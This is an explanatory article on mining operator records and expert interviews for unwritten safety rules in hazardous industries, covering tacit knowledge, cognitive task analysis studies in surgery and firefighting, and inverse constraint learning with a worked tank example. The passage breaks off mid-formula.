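# Mining Operator Records in Hazardous Industries for Unwritten Safety Rules

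## Operator records and unwritten safety rules

Mining operator records for safety rules means searching logs of skilled work for the limits and practices that keep the work safe but appear in no manual. The operators run chemical plants, fly aircraft, perform surgery and drive vehicles. An operator record is any log of what an operator did and the state of the system at the time, such as a control system's list of events, flight data, a video of surgery or the track of a car along a motorway. The aim is to turn these logs into safety specifications, which are explicit, checkable statements of what a system must always or never do. "The level in this tank never exceeds 8 metres" is a safety specification, but "Keep an eye on the level" is not, because nobody could check a recording against it.

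The older way to identify unwritten safety rules is to ask the operators, and psychologists have developed a range of interview methods for doing so. Records offer evidence of what operators did, whether or not they can describe it. It is less clear whether patterns in the records relate to safety, or whether logs of routine shifts can reveal what operators know about emergencies, since those shifts seldom include any.

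### Why procedures are incomplete

High-hazard industries already have many written procedures, often with numbered steps that workers must initial as they go. The basic problem is that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to monitor them and fill the gaps, as Bainbridge (1983) argued about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. She found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

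Nuclear power is a good test of this point because its emergency procedures prescribe so much. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, put crews from two plants through simulated accidents and analysed 38 runs on video. The accidents were a leak of reactor coolant into a connected system and a loss of the water supply that carries heat away. In every scenario, crews met something that the procedures did not fully cover. In one version of the leak, they had to find and isolate it without explicit guidance. In the other, a suitable procedure existed, but the rules for moving between procedures did not always lead crews to it. Most crews looked for the source anyway, using schematics and alarm printouts.

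The researchers chose these scenarios for their difficulty, so the study gives no estimate of how often procedures leave gaps in a working plant. Recordings of qualified operators also contain mistakes as well as knowledge, and not every crew in the study filled these gaps well. In each scenario, at least one crew had trouble identifying the source of the problem. One caution in the procedure allowed crews to start a safety system early, but most did not recognise that they had the choice.

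Procedures also differ from how operators do the job on a normal day, which researchers call "work as done". Some of the difference comes from procedures that nobody has updated. A healthcare worker quoted in HindSight (2017), a magazine of the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, reported that 28 per cent of one organisation's 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines were out of date. Some of the difference is deliberate. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed staff of a large chemical company. The 26 workers who used procedures estimated that they deviated from them about 31 per cent of the time on average, with answers ranging from 0 to 90 per cent. Thirteen administrators guessed about 20 per cent, and the three of them who worked from internal error reports guessed 5 per cent. These are self-reports from one company, but the low figure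 matters to anyone who plans to work from records, because a deviation that causes no trouble is unlikely to end up in an error report.

Experienced people supply the missing knowledge as long as they run the plant, but automation changes that. Bainbridge observed that designers leave operators the tasks they cannot think how to automate. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Current work on automation still relies heavily on documents. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents, built on large language models, that plan a plant's recovery from faults. These agents need plant-specific knowledge, which is scattered across different kinds of engineering document. In *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*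 (2026), a language model reads fixed documents before a controller's training begins and condenses them into cards. Each card links an action to the measurement it moves, the direction of the change and the delay. The language model is given no operating data, so if operators know of a dangerous interaction between two valves but nobody has written it down, the cards will not include it.

### Unrecorded knowledge and tacit knowledge

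Tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that a person uses in acting but cannot fully state. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. His explanation is that a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole performance. If she shifts her attention to the details, the performance breaks down, as when a batsman watches the bat instead of the ball. On this account, an operator who cannot explain a decision is not necessarily careless or secretive.

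Polanyi also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. An operator could likewise respond to one cue and sincerely report another. In *Learning and understanding human skill*, Urbančič (2001) reviews experiments on controlling cranes and similar systems and notes that people's descriptions of their own performance are incomplete and can contradict the recordings. Interview studies have since tried to measure how much experts leave out.

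This looks like a strong argument for records, and Polanyi partly supports it. Motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its elements, can identify acts that the performer could not have named. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover how to coordinate them. That objection matters more for copying a skill than for setting limits on it. A rule that keeps a tank's level below 8 metres can be correct and useful without reproducing how a good operator holds the level steady.

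Much unwritten knowledge is not tacit in this strict sense. The sociologist Harry Collins uses the word more broadly and distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge, as he describes it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, is tacit "for no deep reason". Either someone is keeping a secret, or the person who knows has not realised that others need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, and science can in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a social group. His example is a master baker's judgement of how much variation in a loaf is acceptable, and he sees no foreseeable way to write this kind of knowledge down.

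Asking a well-chosen question is often the easiest way to recover what Collins calls relational knowledge. Urbančič describes a volunteer who was learning to control a simulated crane. His best time fell from about 76 seconds to 57 after a discussion with other learners, and he credited a single numerical detail that he had not known. Another volunteer in the same discussion came away confused and did not improve. Recordings are most valuable for bodily skill and for cues that operators use without noticing, because questions cannot recover these. They are least useful for collective knowledge, since a log of what a crew did contains little about what the crew would have found unacceptable. The kinds are hard to separate in practice because, as Collins observes, they usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them.

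### A tank and three forms of rule

Suppose a tank has a pump at the inlet, a valve at the outlet and an alarm that sounds when the level passes 7 metres. The tank may overflow above 8 metres. When the level reaches 7.2 metres, the operator can clear the alarm by opening the valve, slowing the pump or raising the alarm limit to 7.5 metres. Opening the valve lowers the level but sends more liquid to the equipment downstream. Slowing the pump also lowers the level but holds more liquid back upstream. Raising the limit silences the alarm without lowering the level. Field records show that operators of real plants do raise limits, sometimes with good reason, because a limit that suits one way of running a plant can be too low for another.

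A rule mined from this tank's records might describe a forbidden region, meaning a set of states or actions that the operator avoids. Such a rule is called a constraint, and an example is "The level stays at or below 8 metres at every moment." *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a research field by the task of inferring from demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of skilled behaviour, the implicit constraints that experts obey. The evidence for a forbidden region is that no demonstration enters it. The region may be dangerous, but it may also be that the pump is too weak to fill the tank that far, or that nobody ever had a reason to go there.

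A rule can instead concern timing, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve opens within 30 seconds", or order, such as "the valve opens before the pump restarts". A checker needs the sequence of events and reliable clocks to test these rules, because a single reading of the level is not enough.

The remaining form is a normal operating range, such as "in steady running the level stays between 4 and 6 metres". This is a statistical description, and somebody has to choose its limits, for instance the band that contains 95 per cent of readings. A level of 6.5 metres is then unusual and perhaps worth a look, but it breaks no safety limit. An automatic controller that treated the range as a constraint would prevent a harmless state, and in a crisis it might not use spare room in the tank that a human operator would readily use.

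Engineers can write all of these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time, and a computer can test each rule against a recording. The test shows whether the recording satisfies the rule, but not whether safety depends on the rule.

### Habit and necessity

Suppose the records show that operators open the valve in 98 of every 100 high-level alarms. Opening the valve is needed for safety only if harm would be more likely without it in the same situation. The only direct evidence of this in the records comes from the two alarms in every 100 when operators did something else. If operators always followed the rule, the records would contain no direct evidence of whether it prevents harm.

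Operators have many reasons unrelated to danger for repeating steps in the same order. They may operate the valve before the pump because its control is closer. One worker told Mendoza and colleagues about finishing everything at ground level before climbing to the top of the car, whatever order the procedure gave. Another explained how two partners settle into a shared routine. Both habits would appear in a log as consistent rules about the order of steps.

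Urbančič's crane experiments show that operators can do the same task in very different styles. Six volunteers each made 200 attempts to steady a simulated crane at a target, and all six learned to do it. Some worked fast but less reliably, while others avoided large angular accelerations and took longer. An algorithm trained only on the cautious volunteers could infer an upper limit on acceleration that the faster ones would break while still completing the task. But the faster volunteers were also less reliable, so a cautious habit can add a real margin of safety even when it is not strictly necessary.

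The opposite inference, that a step is unnecessary because workers skip it, is no safer. Ashraf, Jei and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, filmed workers on a training simulator of an offshore oil platform as they flushed a column that shows the fluid level in a separation vessel. In the run they charted, the worker closed two isolating valves in the reverse of the written order, opened a vent valve quickly when the procedure said to open it slowly, and never emptied the drained fluids into the proper tank. The job ended without incident. The order of the two valves probably does not matter, because both are shut before anything drains. Opening the vent slowly seems more likely to protect against a sudden release, and such a step can seem pointless through hundreds of uneventful runs. Ashraf and colleagues could not tell which deviations mattered by counting them, so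 they drew up a hierarchy linking each step to the purposes of the task and of the whole system, and asked whether the altered sequence still served those purposes. Answering that question requires knowledge of the equipment that the recording does not supply.

### What each kind of record holds

Process plants keep two main records. The historian is a database of measurements such as levels, flows and temperatures, which many plants compress by discarding small changes. The alarm and event log is the control system's time-stamped list of alarms, operator actions and system messages. *Operation Analysis of Ethylene Plant by Event Correlation Analysis*, by Noda, Takai and Higuchi, uses a log from a Japanese ethylene plant with two board operators. Each line gives only a time, a tag name and whether the event was an alarm or an operation. The log recorded 51,640 events of 1,771 types in one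 month.

In a log of that kind, all three responses to the tank alarm look much the same because each appears as an alarm followed by an operation. An analyst who has a list of what the tags mean may be able to tell from the tag name whether the operator touched the valve, the pump or the alarm limit. Only the historian shows whether the level fell. The ethylene plant's control system recorded events every minute, and if the time stamps are no finer than that, an analyst can't use them to check a 30-second rule.

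The control system mostly doesn't record work done by hand. Column flushing consists largely of turning valves and loosening plugs with a wrench, and Ashraf and colleagues had to fit cameras to the workers' hard hats to see it. The control system also misses preparation. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who considers raising the alarm limit and decides against it also leaves no entry, although that decision may be the shift's best evidence of a safety rule.

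Flight recorders capture altitude, airspeed, attitude, engine settings and control positions in a far more regular form than a plant log. Airlines compare these data with preset thresholds, a routine called flight data monitoring, or FOQA in the United States. This comparison finds what somebody already thought to look for. The data do not include what the pilots saw through the windscreen or said to each other. A separate recorder captures cockpit speech, but airlines do not routinely analyse it.

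In surgery the main record is video, mostly from the camera used inside the body in keyhole operations. Surgical robots also record the position and movement of each instrument. The video shows only what is in the camera's view, and many systems do not measure how hard an instrument presses on tissue. If a surgeon stops short of a blood vessel, the recording may show the pause but not whether sight, touch or knowledge of anatomy prompted it.

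Vehicle trajectories are lists of positions and speeds over time, which researchers collect with drones, roadside cameras or sensors on the cars. They cover many drivers and include the neighbouring traffic, so an analyst can measure gaps and closing speeds directly. A drone usually follows each car for only a short stretch of road, and it doesn't record where the driver is looking. A driver who slows beside a row of parked vans may be allowing for a child who could step out from between them or looking for a parking space.

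## Interview studies: what experts can and cannot say

Interviews can supply what most logs lack, including the reason for an action, the cue that prompted it and the options the person rejected. For example, a driver who slows beside parked vans can say whether she was worried about a child or looking for a space. Knowledge elicitation means obtaining knowledge from experts by interview, observation or structured exercise. Cognitive task analysis is a family of elicitation methods that draw out the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. Experts leave out a good deal when they describe what they do, and several studies in surgery have tried to measure how much.

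### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to reproduce the judgement of specialists in expert systems, programs that reasoned from a large store of rules, many of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Somebody first had to get the rules from the specialists, and this was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

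Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, described the usual routine for turning expert knowledge into rules. An interviewer learned the basics of the job, then asked an expert to recite the procedure for a typical case and for some unusual ones. System builders encoded the answers as rules, looked for gaps and contradictions, and revised the rules until they seemed complete. Klein and MacGregor warned that the best experts were often too busy to take part, and that organisations tended to judge expertise by rank or years of service. The format of the questions could also distort the answers. A technician who doesn't normally think in fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) may misdescribe his reasoning if the interviewer makes him use one.

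For a 1987 study of people who interpret aerial photographs, the psychologist Robert Hoffman read the basic literature before interviewing anyone, so that he wouldn't waste the expert's time with questions such as "What is limestone?" But written sources leave out some of what experts know. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. Hoffman thought that no formal procedure was likely to allow such a rule, although it is precise enough to test against past mornings. Mining the weather office's records would probably not have revealed the rule, since weather instruments don't record how much of a building the forecaster can see.

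### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in studies of fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. They reasoned that experts handle routine cases automatically and have little to say about them, while in a completely novel case an expert is effectively a novice. So they ask about events in between, which were unusual but went well because somebody had the experience to handle them.

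The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident, usually from the previous three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. Klein and MacGregor also look for errors, which they consider good evidence of how people use their knowledge. The expert then tells the story with as little interruption as possible. Next, the interviewer and expert build a timeline of what the expert saw and did, often with a sketch map, and use it to sort out gaps and inconsistencies.

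The interviewer then goes back over the timeline. Wherever the expert's understanding of the situation changed, the interviewer asks which cues changed it and what new goals, if any, the expert formed. At each decision, the interviewer asks what else the expert could have done, what a less experienced officer might have chosen, and why the expert rejected those options. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness, realised that it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment and settled on a ladder belt. A video of the rescue would have shown the belt but not the options he rejected. Another commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. A radio log might record that order without mentioning the danger that prompted it.

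The interviewer also asks what-if questions, such as what might have happened if the commander had not acted. These questions can help determine whether a habit is also a safety rule, which records cannot show when every operator follows the same practice. If asked what would have happened had she left the valve shut at 7.2 metres, the tank operator might answer that the inflow tends to surge after that alarm and the tank would have overflowed within minutes. That would be a reason to treat the practice as a safety rule, and an engineer could check the claim about surges against the plant's measurements. If she answers that nothing would have happened, the practice may be only a habit. Either answer is her belief about an event that did not take place.

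A full interview can take two hours and requires a skilled interviewer. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a simpler version that she and her colleagues designed for the US Navy. In one exercise, the expert breaks a task into three to six steps and marks the ones that demand difficult thinking. In another, the interviewer asks for short examples of particular skills, such as spotting an anomaly or working around unreliable equipment. The third replaces the remembered incident with a simulated one, so nobody has to reconstruct the timeline. Militello tested this version with 23 graduate students with no experience of such interviews. After a six-hour workshop, they interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians, and raters found their material relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking, though the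 ratings do not show how much the students missed.

There is some evidence that the original method recovers unwritten knowledge. Militello cites interviews with nurses that brought out expertise missing from the training materials. A separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, specific and useful.

Interviews that start from unusual incidents can recover knowledge about emergencies that routine logs seldom contain, but they may miss ordinary work. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* studied how anaesthesia staff keep normal operations safe, so it showed experts charts of busy but ordinary situations, such as placing a breathing tube, and asked them to reflect on those rather than on a critical incident.

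### Thinking aloud, watching video and listing steps

In a think-aloud protocol, people report their thoughts while they work on a problem. This avoids relying on memories that are weeks or months old, but researchers can't schedule an emergency, and a commander at a real fire is unlikely to agree to give a running commentary. Klein and MacGregor also point out that experts may have little to report about familiar tasks, because they do them quickly and automatically, while an unfamiliar problem produces a richer commentary but makes less use of their expertise.

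Researchers can also play a recording to an expert and ask questions about it. Dias, Zenati and colleagues, in *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, filmed one coronary bypass operation from the patient's arrival to departure and cut the film into 14 clips, one for each main step. They showed the clips to three surgeons, three anaesthetists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, they asked about the decisions in that step, the critical communications, the problems that could occur and the ways to prevent or solve them. Sixteen hours of interviews produced 33 decision points, 23 communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. All nine mentioned the decision about when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine. The pitfalls are the closest of these to safety rules. Many of them could not have been mined from the film, because it contains only the problems that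 occurred in that one operation.

Structured step-listing interviews work through a task action by action. In the version called PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation), an expert is filmed solving a set problem and then reviews the recording with the interviewer. For every action, the interviewer asks what information led to it, what resulted, what else could have resulted and what each outcome would mean. Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, adapted this method to the insertion of a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. They chose it partly because the procedure is almost linear, since a doctor usually responds to a failed step by trying it again.

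A list of steps and their possible outcomes is easier to turn into a checklist than the story of a fire. Some entries already resemble rules about the order of steps, such as confirming that the guide wire is in the correct vessel before widening the opening. The critical decision method is better suited to work where the situation keeps changing and it is hard to recognise what is going on.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

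For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and to explain steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and answered detailed questions about the recording. From these interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decision points, then counted how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

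| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decision points as 16 in one place and 14 in another, but the percentages for surgeons B and C are only possible with 16. One decision is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A safety specification would need to state that limit, but even the completed list contains only a reminder that the surgeon must judge it, with no amount of force or sign that the surgeon has reached it.

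*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a later experiment that classified the omissions in more detail and measured what interviews added. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then interviewed them and three more surgeons, and compiled a "gold standard" list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71 per cent), 14 of the 27 action steps (51 per cent) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73 per cent). They explained how to carry out only 13 per cent of the action steps.

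These experts named an average of 20 of the 46 items when first asked to describe the operation. Prompting raised the average to 31. They could put into words at least 11 of the 26 items they had first left out, so that part of their knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's strict sense. The average expert still left out the other 15, which were presumably on the list because another surgeon had supplied them.

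Researchers often cite such figures to show that experts cannot reliably describe their own work. Recordings would fill only some of the gaps. A camera over the patient would capture most of the 27 actions and much of the surgeon's technique, which the experts seldom explained. It would show little of the clinical knowledge and decisions, where the experts left out the most.

### How the "complete" list affects the percentages

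The percentage of steps that experts omit depends on which steps the researcher counts as the complete procedure. Sullivan and colleagues found no established list for colonoscopy in the literature, so they built one, with a single analyst, from the same three surgeons whose omissions they were measuring. They acknowledge that other experts might have produced different results. A surgeon had to mention every item on the combined list to score 100 per cent, so if the list included one surgeon's personal habit, the other two would appear to omit a step they may never have used. The list could also lead to an undercount of omissions, because it would not include a step that all three surgeons forgot.

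The length of the list is partly a choice. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) also studied cricothyrotomy at the University of Southern California. They interviewed six trauma surgeons and wrote a checklist of 17 steps, while the 2014 list has 27 actions, 14 items of knowledge and 5 decisions. An expert who says "prepare the equipment" might get full marks on a coarse list but miss several items on a fine one.

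Experts may omit some steps for reasons other than automatic skill. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a teacher might skip these because the trainee can see them happening or already knows about them. Sullivan and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking for a second, complete description after the procedure, and report that the surgeons' accounts were still incomplete. The evidence that experts leave out important material is fairly convincing because the two studies used different procedures and got similar results, but it doesn't justify applying a precise figure such as 70 per cent to pilots or control room operators.

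### How many experts, and at what cost

Researchers usually interview experts until they learn nothing new, a point they call saturation. Estimates of how many experts this takes vary widely. Sullivan and colleagues cite a figure of two to five from research in other fields, and Riggle and colleagues cite three or four for catheter insertion. A framework from two surgical societies, *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, typically calls for more than 15. Its interviewers ask about the steps of the procedure, but also about errors the experts have made or seen and common reasons for a repeat operation. These additional questions may explain some of the difference, because one surgeon will have met only a few of the things that can go wrong.

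The catheter study offers some support for this explanation. Riggle and colleagues began with published descriptions and an interview with one doctor, then sent a survey to 52 others and received 13 usable replies. The survey added no new steps, but it supplied most of the 39 decision points on the final list. The list of actions therefore stopped growing well before the list of judgements, so two or three interviews may be too few for learning safety rules.

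Interviewing to saturation in one workplace can also miss a precaution that is standard elsewhere. The Mayo Clinic strongly recommends measuring the pressure in the vessel to confirm that the catheter is in a vein, but none of the experts Riggle and colleagues consulted mentioned this check. Records from the same hospital would probably have had the same gap, since doctors who didn't mention the check were probably not making it.

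The choice of experts also matters. Riggle and colleagues accepted anyone who had inserted more than 20 catheters, and 3 of their 13 survey respondents were still residents. Hoffman reserves the word "expert" for people whose judgements are unusually accurate and who can handle certain rare or tough cases. He recommends identifying them by more than one kind of evidence, including career histories, measured performance and colleagues' opinions.

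These interviews take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on colonoscopy, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. At 30 hours per procedure, a plant with 200 procedures would need 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one analyst's time. The surgical societies' framework allows three to six months for the interviews on a single operation. Riggle and colleagues replaced most interviews with the survey, which cut the experts' scheduled time to a total of about four hours across four doctors. The researchers' own work still took roughly as long as the usual estimate.

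Mining records has an advantage over interviews because the plant or airline has already collected the records, and a computer can search thousands of hours of them. Someone still has to judge what the patterns mean, which usually involves asking the operators.

### Whether training based on interviews works better

If interviews recover useful knowledge, trainees who receive it should perform better. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to either a cricothyrotomy lesson based on their interviews with experts or the usual lesson. Surgeons who did not know which lesson each trainee had taken then watched the trainees operate on a model. The group with the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of what to do.

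The practical result favours the interviews, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The groups had different instructors, and the one who taught the new lesson had taken part in the interviews. The scoring checklist also came from the interviews, so the group given the new lesson had studied the items it was marked on. Some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with the checklist, and the experiment did not test whether following the checklist makes the operation safer for patients.

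Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over current methods of task analysis. Clark advocates the approach and co-wrote both the colonoscopy study and Campbell's trial. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, agree that training based on these interviews consistently does better than training based on experts' unaided explanations, but they object that earlier studies changed the design of the lessons along with their content. A well-organised lesson could help trainees even if the interviews had added nothing to it.

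Militello reports a project on sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that is hard to spot early in children. Her team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, and collected accounts of 23 real cases. The experienced doctors relied on cues that simulation training often left out, such as cold hands and feet, so the team wrapped the training mannequin's limbs in ice. The team also used the accounts to design scenarios, starting some early in the illness, when a doctor can easily miss the signs. In a test with 18 doctors, the odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with no difference. The test also did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. Faculty at the hospital believe the training has helped, and the hospital has kept using it.

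### Memory, rationalisation and disagreement

The critical decision method depends on memory, and people remember vivid or recent events more easily than ordinary ones. An expert may choose a dramatic incident that is unrepresentative of the job, or fill a gap in the story with what usually happens. Building a timeline partly guards against these errors because the expert has to go over the events more than once. Militello cites work in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after the first interview. This consistency is reassuring, although a person can repeat the same mistake for years. In a process plant, the interviewer should have the alarm and event log at hand when building the timeline, because it can provide an independent check on at least the order of events.

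Rationalisation is harder to detect. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions can lead people to give more elaborate reasons than they had at the time. This is a particular problem if their theory of expert decisions is right. In that theory, an experienced commander recognises a situation as typical and usually acts on the first workable option, so there may have been no chain of reasoning to report. They found cues especially difficult to obtain for such decisions, and easier when the expert had had time to deliberate. Questions about what the commander saw and expected are probably safer than questions about motives, though people can also be wrong about the cues they used, as in the electric-shock experiments that Polanyi cited.

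Process operators have the same trouble explaining their decisions. Chemical Processing's *Build Operator Expertise Faster* (2009) describes a trainee who entered a temperature adjustment and asked whether the number would do. The trainer said yes, without explaining why that number was better than another. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, which is based on interviews with kidney surgeons, suggests that surgeons may also have learned to compensate for missing information and so no longer notice that they need it.

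Even when experts can explain what they do, they may disagree. Operators in the Chemical Processing article had different ideas of what makes an event critical. Some counted any unexpected change, while others counted only a problem with no explanation. Still others said that an unusual event they had responded to was simply part of the job. A rule to call for help in a critical situation would mean something different to each group.

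When experts differ, interview studies usually seek agreement. For *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons revised a description of a hand operation until they had "a single, optimum method". The project behind *Development of the European Laparoscopic Intermediate Urological Skills LUSs2 Curriculum* turned the interview results into statements and put them to an average of 61 experts from 17 countries over two rounds. A large panel is less likely to adopt one person's habit as a rule, but merging the answers discards evidence that could help identify safety rules. If two groups of surgeons do the same steps in opposite orders with equally good results, the order is probably not a safety rule. Dias and colleagues instead kept every answer and reported how many of the nine experts had given it. That preserves the disagreement, but a warning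 that only one expert mentions could reflect either a personal quirk or the memory of a rare accident.

The analyst can introduce further variation. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, noted that the two main publications on the method gave little guidance on how to analyse the interviews, so two analysts could draw different rules from the same transcript. Some projects have checked for this by measuring agreement between analysts, but Sullivan and colleagues could not because they had only one analyst.

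## Theory: what recorded behaviour reveals about a hidden limit

An algorithm applies the same explicit procedure to every recording, unlike an analyst reading interview transcripts, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations, usually assuming that the expert's goal is known. It relies on the idea that if an operator never takes a course of action that would serve the goal better, something along that course is probably forbidden.

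### The inverse problem

Let xₜ be the state of the system at time t, such as the level and flows in a tank, and let uₜ be the operator's action, such as a valve position. The dynamics f give the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The reward r(x, u) is a number for each combination of state and action, such as the profit earned in that minute. The constraint function c(x, u) is positive wherever the combination is forbidden. An ideal expert chooses actions that

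maximise Σ r(xₜ, uₜ), subject to c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t.

In the inverse problem, the algorithm takes the reward and the expert's trajectories (the recorded sequences of states and actions) and has to find c. Some methods also need the dynamics, while others estimate them from the recordings. If the tank has an upper limit of b metres, then c is the level minus b, and b is the unknown. Such a constraint can forbid states and actions, but it cannot express a rule about timing unless the state includes a clock.

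Liu and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which every trajectory must satisfy, from soft ones, which need to hold only on average over many trajectories. An overflow limit should be hard, because a soft one would allow occasional overflows as long as the average stayed low. Liu and colleagues also explain that most methods assume the reward is known because many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour.

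### The tank calculation

Suppose an analyst doesn't know where the tank overflows, but does know that the hourly profit in pounds at level h is

P(h) = 100 − 4(9.5 − h)².

Profit peaks at £100 when the level is 9.5 metres. The operators hold the tank at 8 metres, where it earns £91, and the recorded level never goes higher. At 8.1 metres it would earn £92.16. If the operators know this, want the money and have a pump strong enough to raise the level, then something must be stopping them just above 8 metres.

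The records can't show whether 9 metres is forbidden, because the level has to pass through 8.1 metres to get there. If only the band from 8 to 8.1 metres were forbidden, the operators would behave as they would if every level above 8 metres were forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) proved a general version of this in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If the state can move by at most Δx between one time step and the next, the only states that can be proved unsafe from safe demonstrations lie within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. With continuous recordings, only the edge itself can be proved unsafe.

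Now suppose profit peaks at 8 metres instead, so that P(h) = 100 − 4(8 − h)². An operator who maximises profit would hold the level at 8 metres with or without a limit. The records would be the same as before, but they would no longer be evidence of a limit. Telling the two cases apart requires the profit curve, which is not in the log.

Even a real barrier may not mark the point where harm occurs. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, the method finds all the states from which nobody can be sure of preventing failure. This set is larger than the set of failures themselves. If the tank overflows at 8.5 metres, but a surge can add half a metre before the valve takes effect, the inferred limit is 8 metres. An operator needs this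 limit in practice, but it depends on the valve as well as the tank, so a faster valve would raise it.

### Generating better-paying alternatives

Chou and colleagues turned the central inference into a search. Their program starts from a safe demonstration and a quantity to be minimised, such as path length. It then looks for trajectories between the same start and goal that have a lower value of that quantity and respect the system's known constraints, including its dynamics and control limits. If the demonstration had the lowest value of any safe trajectory, every trajectory with a lower value must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

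The program finds these trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts with one trajectory that is more efficient than the demonstration, alters it in a random direction by a random distance that keeps it more efficient and physically possible, and repeats. It then divides the space of states into cells and labels each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration passes through must be labelled 0, and every more efficient trajectory must pass through at least one cell labelled 1. A solver searches for labels that satisfy both conditions.

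Usually many sets of labels are solutions. A cell must be unsafe if no solution remains when it is marked safe, so the program tests each cell this way. A long trajectory adds little information because the violation could be anywhere along it. To narrow down the location, the program alters short stretches of a demonstration, or even a single point.

Chou and colleagues illustrated the gain on a grid of 25 cells, which has about 33.6 million possible unsafe regions. Four demonstrations alone narrowed these to 256 candidates, and adding the more efficient paths that the demonstrators had not taken left three. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three, because every more efficient path that passed through one of the two doubtful cells also passed through the other.

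They also tried the method on people, who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. Human steering is not perfectly efficient, so a slightly more efficient path might also be safe. The researchers treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability that a path was unsafe to zero as the two costs became equal. The resulting map of the obstacle had the largest error of all their experiments. With a similar allowance, the tank would no longer provide evidence of a limit, because an operator content to come within 10 per cent of the best profit could stop at £91 an hour even if there were no limit.

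### Maximum-likelihood inference

Another approach is to find the constraint that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. It assumes that experts choose better-paying trajectories more often, but not always. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula for the probability of a trajectory τ that satisfies the constraint:

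P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z.

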